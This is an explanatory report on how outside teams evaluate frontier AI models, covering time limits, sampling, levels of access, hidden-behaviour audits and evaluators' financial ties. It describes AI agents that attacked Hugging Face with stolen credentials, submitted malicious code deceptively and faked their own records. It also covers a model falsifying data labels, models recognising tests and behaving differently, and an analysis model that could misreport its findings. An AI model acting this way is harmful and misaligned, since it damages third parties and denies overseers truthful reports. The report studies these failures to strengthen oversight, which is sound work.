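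New tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, based on serious software flaws that nobody had published. He said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Next, the team has to make its tests work with the new model. When software crashes or tools time out, someone has to find out why before the scores can be trusted. Even Anthropic, which had its own model for longer than any outsider, left out 3 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, because of infrastructure and timing constraints. The tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation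 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that about 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. A team without time to identify the impossible tasks will count them as failures by the model, which makes the model look less capable than it is.

Elicitation comes after that, and a hurried team may never reach it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as writing in 2025 that it expected o3 to score higher with more elicitation effort. The difference can be large, as in an Anthropic test where Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and about 40 hours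 to reach 300-fold. By that estimate, the experimental scaffold raised the model's best result from slightly less than a day's human work to more than a week's. Anthropic cites the result as a reason to think that models with highly effective scaffolds may be close to its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher.

Extra elicitation effort doesn't always raise a score by much. On a set of 500 software repair tasks, an instruction to work more thoroughly raised Opus 4.6's score only from 80.8% to 81.4%. But a team can't know beforehand whether extra effort will help on a given test, so if its report describes only one round of elicitation, readers can't tell whether another round would have raised the score.

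Time also matters in trials with human participants. For each of three models in turn, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level expertise to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, then counted the critical failures in each one.

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |

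The groups with more days made fewer critical errors, and the newest model appeared less helpful than the one before it. Since the models differed too, nobody can tell how much the extra day contributed. Anthropic acknowledges alongside the results that the time allowed may explain some of the difference, but it doesn't mention the days in its summary of the release decision, where it says that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. This probably didn't affect the decision, because 6.6 failures is far above the 1.8 at which Anthropic would have become concerned. Readers who use such a trial to compare two models should still check that both groups had the same amount of time.

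Teams tend to leave reading the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, until last. Anthropic was still correcting Opus 4.6's scores a month after release, because an improved method of detecting cheating had found answers that the model reached in unintended ways. The corrections were tiny, such as from 53.1% to 53.0% on one difficult exam. A more worrying case was an Anthropic exercise with deliberately misaligned models, in which automatic scores alone could not distinguish some of the dangerous models from ordinary ones that were merely erratic, so people had to read the transcripts. A team that has no time to do this and reports only scores may miss a hazard that its own transcripts show.

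### How many attempts are enough?

A short window also limits how often a team can repeat each test. If a model misbehaves in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of every 10,000 runs in Apollo's tests, which gives us a realistic rate to use as an example. The table shows how likely a team would be to see a behaviour with that true rate, a more common behaviour and a rarer one.

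| True rate of the behaviour | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 17 in 10,000 | 16% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

With 100 runs, a team would most likely have reported that Astra never falsified the labels. Rates this low can still matter once a model is in wide use. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will occur about 100 times in a million, and a team with 1,000 runs has only about one chance in ten of seeing it before then. A team that sees no cases in 1,000 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A careful report gives the number of runs so that readers can work out this limit.

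A team with a fixed budget has to choose between running a few scenarios many times and running many scenarios a few times. Repeated runs help the team find a rare behaviour it already suspects, but they reveal nothing about other scenarios, so a wider range of scenarios is better for finding hazards that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic's main automated audit of Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 queries to the model, based on about 750 starting instructions. Anthropic says that an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures, because real use is so much larger.

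The number of attempts affects measured skill in the same way. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A team that tries once will probably record a failure, but 30 attempts give about a 79% chance of at least one success. Anthropic gives its models 30 attempts at such challenges. An attacker can also retry, so the result of a single attempt understates the danger.

As models take on longer tasks, each attempt uses up more of the testing window. Astra's first working attack on a browser took 29 hours, so three full days would have been enough for two such attempts in sequence. To make more in that time, a team has to run them in parallel, which requires computing power.

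### Computing power and who supplies it

Evaluators reach an unreleased model through a connection that the developer controls. According to Axios, researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. The rate limit caps how much text the model will process in a given time. Researchers soon reach the cap and can't finish large tests before the release.

Suppose, for example, that one run of a long task uses two million tokens and the connection allows one million a minute. A thousand runs then take about 33 hours. If four teams share the connection equally, each needs more than five days for the same work, which is longer than AISI had for its whole test of Opus 4.6. The developer has not refused these teams anything, and it can truthfully write in the system card that all four tested the model before release.

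Money also limits what a red team can do. In six days of work on the Hugging Face incident, METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied as free credits. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Even at the original limit, they could have used as many tokens in a few minutes as CAISI did in its week of hacking tests. These terms were unusually generous, and METR says that the higher limits helped a great deal. But OpenAI could have withheld them, so the strength of the search depended on the developer's goodwill.

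UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by the French institute INESIA on how a team with limited resources should ration its effort. The team should first settle which decision its work will inform and which results would change that decision. It should then run light tests for signs of problems worth pursuing in depth, and state the limits of the work in its report. This approach is sensible for abilities that show up early and grow. It is less safe for rare or hidden behaviour, because a light test will usually miss it and the team will move on. A team that works this way should say in its report which hazards got only a light test.

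### Three researchers and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of a small team with a very large job. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, about matters such as the order of events, the agents' reasoning and any attempts at concealment.

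The original plan was for the investigators to spend two days at OpenAI's premises at the end of July 2026. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. During the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. Some of these overlapped with the first set, so the investigators had about 1,300 distinct transcripts in total. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

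Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of the agents' aims shifted greatly during the third visit, in the last two days of the investigation. Until then, the investigators had not known how the agents divided up their work, or that some had learned to fake parts of their own records. They reached a decent understanding of many of these points only on the final day. They had also mistaken the name of one leading agent for a phase in a project. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its account would have looked confident but lacked several of the main findings.

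The three investigators could not have read all the evidence themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words and would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all three had read for 12 hours on each of the six days, they would have finished about two such transcripts between them.

METR had published a description of a full investigation before this one. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation left out much of what a full one would cover, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", and METR had already acknowledged this in a long account of the work's limits.

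### When AI agents do the reading

The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, many of which managed other agents. Together the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

METR first warns of plain mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for faked records found 96 transcripts containing them but missed others, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. METR expects there are more errors it hasn't caught.

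The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the act. METR worries that it may therefore have described the agents' motives too charitably, or exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

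GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, could also have deliberately misreported its findings. METR saw no specific case of this but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model.

Some of the findings deserve more trust than others. The investigators checked how complete their data were by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Counts backed by this kind of check are fairly solid, and so are direct quotations from the transcripts. A summary of why the agents acted as they did is much weaker evidence when another agent wrote it from a record that no person has read in full.

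METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but it also says that the job would have been completely infeasible in six days without the agents. To show that its AI assistants are reliable enough, a hurried team could test them as it would test a newcomer, by hiding a few known examples in the data and reporting how many they found. It could also have a model from a different developer repeat some of the analysis to see whether the results agree.

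Developers face the same problem in their own tests. Anthropic's staff were short of time, so they used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such a role to influence how its own abilities are measured, and that hurried staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It judged that the risk was not significant in this case, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model. That reason is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence came from tests the model had helped to repair.

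### Longer windows or earlier tests?

Developers have reasons to keep testing short. Each week of testing delays a product while competitors release theirs. The model may also change during testing, leaving a thorough report that describes a version nobody will use. When TechCrunch reported METR's complaint about how little time it had to test o3, OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

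Anthropic found that different snapshots of Opus 4.6 had different strengths, some scoring better in biology and others in hacking or autonomous work. It ran its slowest tests, the expert red-teaming and the trials with human participants, on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, then compared automated scores to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the final version. Outside evaluators could divide their work in the same way, doing the slow parts on an early checkpoint and keeping the last few days to repeat the most important tests on the release version. The comparison covers only what the automated tests measure, so it could miss a hazard that appears late in training.

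Some evaluators want to go further and test routinely during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, because about 95% of the agents involved were running a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended for production. A longer testing window before release would not have covered that model.

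Earlier testing would also ease the shortage of time, since a team that sees a model months before release can build scenarios for it and find out which of its tests are broken. Apollo may soon be able to try this. Mother Jones reports that Apollo is to work inside OpenAI for four months, under an arrangement OpenAI announced later in 2026.

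## What can a team find with deeper access to the model?

Even a team with four months can answer only the questions that its access allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the forms of access that developers give or could give outside evaluators. It treats access to the model, information about it and testing time separately, because a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another. The table uses the paper's classes for access to the model and adds a question that each form helps to answer. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.

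| Form of access | Class | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading replies | Black-box | What does the model do with these inputs? |
| Several checkpoints | Black-box | When did an ability appear, and does an early result still hold? |
| Visible reasoning | Black-box | Did the model fail, decline, or suspect a test? |
| Helpful-only model | Black-box | What could the model do if it never refused? |
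| Safety filters switched off | Black-box | How much of the protection comes from the model itself? |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | How close did the model come to a different answer? |
| Fine-tuning on the team's own data | Grey-box | What can a little more training bring out? |
| Reading some activations | Grey-box | Does the model register something that its replies don't show? |
| Reading and changing all the internals | White-box | Which internal process causes the behaviour? |
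| Fine-tuning with a custom loss function | White-box | What can training towards any chosen goal bring out? |

"Black-box access" can therefore mean anything from a public chat window to a helpful-only model with its reasoning visible and its filters off. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, would count as black-box. Readers learn more from a list of the access a team had than from the label "black-box".

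The grey-box label is ambiguous too. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as grey-box when the team supplies only the data, and as white-box when it also chooses the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) places all fine-tuning beyond ordinary grey-box access. Being able to fine-tune makes a large difference when a model has hidden abilities, but readers can't tell from the label "grey-box" whether a team could do it.

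### How the extra access helps

A team that can read a model's reasoning can interpret a low score differently. Reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning gave Apollo grounds to doubt the model's low rates of misconduct. But written reasoning is incomplete, and AISI's work on Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Switching off the filters lets a team test the model separately. Suppose a product blocks 99% of dangerous requests. If the filters do nearly all of the blocking, the model will refuse almost none of the requests that get past them. A team that can test only the complete product can't tell how much of the blocking the filters do.

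Access to output probabilities saves a team a great deal of sampling. Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token, but an ordinary user sees only the one it picks. If a model answers "yes" to some question once in 10,000 times, a team that can only sample may need many thousands of runs to see that answer once, while a team with output probabilities can read its probability after one query. The method works less well for long answers, because the same harmful advice can be worded in countless ways, each with a tiny probability.

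Probabilities also make ordinary test scores steadier. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the luck of a single run gives its score a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about five percentage points. Averaging the probabilities removes this error, provided that the model answers directly. If it reasons at length first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

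Activations may provide evidence that no set of replies could. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. With black-box access, a team can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the activations, it can train a simple classifier on them to guess whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't tell, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. But a better classifier might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

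### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues' main argument is that a team can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so it has to guess which ones matter and will probably miss a failure that needs an unusual trigger. White-box access makes the search more efficient because the team can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, while a black-box team has to estimate this from many queries. A white-box team can also change the model's activations directly, which may expose a failure even if nobody has found the prompt that causes it. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the black-box tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

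Both sides of this debate have a stake in the outcome. Casper's co-authors include Marius Hobbhahn and two other members of Apollo, which would benefit from deeper access. When Google lobbied the EU in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as input and output testing, than direct access to its source code.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. They compare four things a developer could open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's untrained architecture and the finished model. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so only the finished model shows how the system behaves. Black-box access to it reveals few trade secrets and costs little. The auditor can also run the same test on many models,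 however their developers built them.

Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests aren't always sufficient, because the tests can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They suggest adding other evidence, such as output probabilities, where the question requires it.

The two papers are partly about different claims. Cen and Alur's running example is a New York City law that requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. The auditor compares how often the tool selects applicants of each sex and race, which requires only a large enough set of applications and the tool's decisions on them. Black-box access suits claims like this about how a system treats a known range of inputs. It can't prove that no prompt will get a model to help with a weapon, because that claim covers every possible input. Deeper access can't prove it either, but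 it gives the team more ways to find a counterexample.

One of Cen and Alur's reasons, that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, no longer holds for the most capable models. It is reasonable for a tool that scores one application at a time, but a model like Astra may recognise a test and behave differently.

Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and requires whoever disputes it to supply the evidence. If the presumption is that the model is safe, a weak team that finds nothing leaves it in place. If the presumption is that the model is dangerous, the same result is too little evidence to overturn it, so the developer has a reason to offer the team more access.

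### Recovering hidden abilities

Researchers can measure what deeper access adds by hiding something in a model and seeing which testers find it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. To a tester without the password, such a model appears to lack them. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations often recovered the full ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow part of the subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, rewarding good answers often recovered the ability too, though less reliably.

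Both methods require somebody who can do the task or grade it, so permission to fine-tune is less useful to a team without the right experts. That requirement is a problem when the model may know more than the available specialists. The researchers also caution that a password lock differs from the ways elicitation might fail naturally.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) directly compared attacks that change the prompt with attacks that alter the model. They took Llama 3 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways. Five changed only the input, and six changed the model's activations or weights. They measured the knowledge with a multiple-choice test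 of hazardous biology, on which guessing scores about 25% and the original model scored 70%. For each unlearning method, the table shows the version that best combined forgetting with general ability.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
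| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Average of all eight methods | 28% | 32% | 61% |

A team limited to prompts would have concluded that most of these models had lost the knowledge, but would have recovered most of it if it could alter them. Tamper attack resistance, the method that best resisted this recovery, also damaged the model so badly that it often had trouble writing fluently.

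Fine-tuning was especially effective. Some of the training texts were biology papers, but two results suggest that the models still had the knowledge and were not simply taught it again. Che and colleagues could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, and none of the eight recovered scores was more than a point above the original 70%. A team that reports an ability recovered by fine-tuning should include a similar check on whether the training taught it anew.

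Che and colleagues argue that altering a model is useful even when no attacker could do the same. In their experiments, fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than the best input attack, so it could serve as a cautious estimate of what some undiscovered prompt might achieve. It isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because on the original model the best input attack raised the score to 75%, compared with 71% for the best alteration. The estimate can also be far too pessimistic. If prompts recover 28% and fine-tuning recovers 66%, a developer of a closed model can fairly object that no user has come close to the higher figure. The evidence also comes from one small model and covers only knowledge the researchers knew to look for.

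### Finding a behaviour nobody has described

A team looking for a hidden tendency often doesn't know what to ask about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of a larger Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated the models. It could chat with them and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

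With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviours that showed up in ordinary conversation, such as flattery. The three best tools worked only with the model's inputs and outputs. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse than these. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made little difference. One tool, meant to push the activations towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

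This is evidence that white-box access doesn't always make an audit better. But it doesn't show that a public chat window is enough, because the best tools let the agent control the format of the conversation, which ordinary users may not be able to do. The weak results for white-box tools may also reflect the agent's limitations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, because it neglected the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into a hypothesis. A skilled person might have done better with the same tools.

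The success rates are a rare measurement of something like the detection probability, d. In the earlier example, where 20% of models have a hazard and the team reports everything it finds, a null result leaves a 13.9% chance that the hazard is present if d is 35.5%, and a 9.5% chance if d is 58%. A real audit would probably do worse than this, since the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

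Results also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models that were easiest to audit. On those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the best tools had little advantage over chat. A team's success on one kind of planted behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its chances with another, and nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that picked up a bad tendency by accident.

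Fine-tuning may help here too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that adjusting a limited number of a model's parameters, using a small, fixed set of examples, revealed hidden behaviours. It did so without the triggers, even though the examples did not closely match the behaviours. A team using this method would not need a long search for the right prompt. The researchers tested it in controlled settings and have yet to compare it with other ways of auditing.

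### When other people can alter the model

Fine-tuning tests matter most when an attacker could fine-tune the model too. An attacker can do this if the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. Che and colleagues cite earlier research in which ten training examples were enough to overcome GPT-3.5's refusals. If a team tests only the unaltered version of such a model, its results may not hold for the version an attacker uses. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its red-teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not mention any fine-tuning tests.

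OpenAI did run such tests before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them. Staff trained them in biology on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and in hacking on security challenges. These versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields.

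According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the larger model had not reached "High". OpenAI also asked whether the release would make dangerous biological help more widely available, and found that at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biology capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

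This null result deserves more credit than one from a team that only sent prompts. OpenAI's staff used the company's own training software and expertise, which few attackers could match. But the conclusion relies partly on o3's rating, and METR had thought o3 would score higher on METR's own tests with more elicitation. OpenAI also can't take back weights that people have downloaded, so attackers can use better methods on them as those methods appear.

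Outsiders can now check OpenAI's conclusion by fine-tuning the published weights, which they can't do with a closed model. But that check comes too late to inform the decision to release them. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has a strong reason to let an outside team fine-tune the model first.

### Information about the model

A team can also learn from documents and from the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues divide this information into four subjects: the training data, the deployment plans, the developer's internal test results and the safeguards. Details of the training data can suggest which hazards to test for. For example, if the developer estimates that some dual-use biology got past its data filters, the team knows to test for biological hazards. The design of the safeguards shows where they might be weak, and internal results help the team avoid repeating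 tests the developer has already done well.

Cen and Alur's example of Facebook shows what information about training can reveal. Around 2017, the system that ranked posts in users' feeds gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weights in 2017 could have asked about them, but would still have needed to test the system to learn what effect they had.

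Developers often offer much less than this. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI attested to METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation had some value because OpenAI had results that METR did not. If OpenAI's staff had found a dangerous ability that METR missed, the company would have had to disclose it, withhold the attestation, or make a false formal statement, which is risky when employees know the truth.

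But the attestation did not let METR check how good OpenAI's tests were. A weak internal test that found nothing would not contradict a null result from METR, so the attestation could be true even if both had missed the same hazard. OpenAI also had to judge what counted as a contradiction. Readers should treat such an attestation as a report that the developer knows of no conflict, which is much weaker evidence than a second successful search.

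Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure about a developer's internal tests. At the lowest, the developer gives yes-or-no attestations. At the middle level, it describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest, it shares full reports and transcripts, so outsiders can see whether a low score came from a real limit or from poor testing. Outsiders can also see whether the developer reported only results with the safeguards switched on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be if those safeguards failed.

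### What deeper access costs, and what is practical now

Developers usually fear most that somebody will steal the weights, and with them the whole model. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) include this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study of the risks of outside access. They consulted 39 experts for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

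Hurel and colleagues' risk ratings don't rise steadily from black-box to white-box access. They rate permission to change the model's internals as the most dangerous form of access, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour. They rate sending prompts and seeing evaluation results as the least risky overall, but even prompts can be used for theft. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to copy its models' abilities. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

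Trade secrets can also leak without anyone taking the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several developers might carry knowledge from one to another, but Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of this because developers regularly recruit each other's researchers.

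Deeper access also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up the accounts, supervise the work and answer questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't renegotiate everything for each model.

Having evaluators work at the developer's site can reduce the risk of theft. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Their main concern was that governments might resist inspections by foreigners, and that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They thought voluntary visits were already possible, and METR's six days at OpenAI in 2026 support this, at least for an investigation of transcripts.

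Evaluators can also work through a controlled interface, which lets them run tests on the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commercial fine-tuning services already work this way, so a developer that sells one should be able to offer outside evaluators the same access. Access to activations needs a more flexible interface, and some combinations of internal data could let a user reconstruct the weights. One proposal is to let evaluators develop their tests with full access to a mock model, then run the finished tests on the real one. In 2024, Casper and colleagues still considered it an open research problem to design an interface that was both flexible and secure.

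Secure enclaves are further from routine use. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a test can run without exposing the model to the evaluator or the test to the developer. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical protection, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that enclaves still required all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy tools probably had to become more efficient before developers could rely on them at scale. Computing on encrypted data would offer even stronger protection, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models.

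The simpler precautions are available now. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, logs of each session and agreements on how evaluators store and destroy what they collect. These don't remove the risk, but they make it more like the risk a developer already accepts from its own employees. A developer that cites security when refusing to let a team fine-tune its model should therefore explain why supervised work on the developer's own servers would not be safe enough.

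## How do financial and other ties weaken a finding?

An evaluator can work on a developer's servers only as long as the developer agrees. Many evaluators also take the developer's money, share its investors or hope for its future business. Each of these ties gives them something to lose if their findings are unwelcome. A tie doesn't prove that a finding is biased, because many people report honestly against their own interests. But readers can rarely observe how a tie affected an evaluator, even though they can often find out that it exists.

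### Six kinds of tie

| Tie | What the evaluator could gain or lose | How it could affect the work |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the test | The next contract | The evaluator proposes questions that the client will like, or words a bad result mildly |
| Investment, in either direction | The value of shares | The evaluator delays or softens news that would lower their value |
| Other business with the developer | A contract worth more than the test | Managers outside the testing team press for a narrower scope or gentler wording |
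| Free computing credits | Research it could not otherwise afford | The developer's generosity limits the effort, and the evaluator avoids a quarrel |
| Hope of more work, a job or a sale | Income, a salary or a buyer | A tester leaves an awkward lead alone |
| Dependence on access | The chance to test the next model | The evaluator accepts a narrow scope, a short window or limits on publication |

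None of these effects requires anyone to falsify a result. In the earlier example, a null result from the strong team with full reporting left a 2.4% chance that the hazard was present. If that team withheld one finding in five, the chance would rise to about 6.5%. That rate is only an illustration, but it shows that even a modest effect would matter.

An organisation that refuses all corporate money can still employ people with ties to AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that testers who come from AI companies may hold shares that they can't yet sell. Others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed.

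### Who pays the main evaluators?

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from donations from sources such as the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

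METR uses a great deal of free computing from developers, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. OpenAI supplied $400,000 worth for six days' work on the Hugging Face incident, equal to about 3% of METR's contributions for 2024. In a report quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free use and work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed in that report that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.

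One critic, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic, so a ban on developers' money doesn't remove every financial link. But a donation from someone with an indirect interest is a much weaker tie than a fee from the developer, and METR names many of its donors, so readers can weigh those ties.

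METR still needs access to the models it tests. Its *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments and labels 19 of them "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". The three without company involvement cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights, so METR could test them without asking anyone. For closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, METR worked with the company each time.

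Apollo Research has the opposite policy on payment. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in established industries, and it generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation. These rules deal with investment and side payments, but a dissatisfied client can still give its next contract to another evaluator.

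SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses in every public report whether the company paid. OpenAI covered the cost of SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5. SecureBio also has a larger tie to OpenAI through another division. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business and has almost the same board, granted $17.2 million to the SecureBio division that builds an early-warning system for disease outbreaks. The division that tests AI models has its own leadership and budget, but both divisions belong to one organisation that might want another grant.

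SecureBio's conduct while the grant was pending is some evidence that the separation worked. In April 2026 its AI division published concerns about GPT-5.5, including that the model would appear to refuse a dangerous question and then give the information in a closely related answer. The OpenAI Foundation went ahead with the grant. One case can't show how SecureBio would behave if a developer punished it for a report.

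Irregular, a venture-backed company, announced $80 million of funding in 2025. Its leading backers included Sequoia Capital, which is also an investor in OpenAI. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million round in August 2026, according to CNBC. Venture investors expect revenue to grow, and the developers are obvious customers. Sequoia has a further interest because it gains if OpenAI does well.

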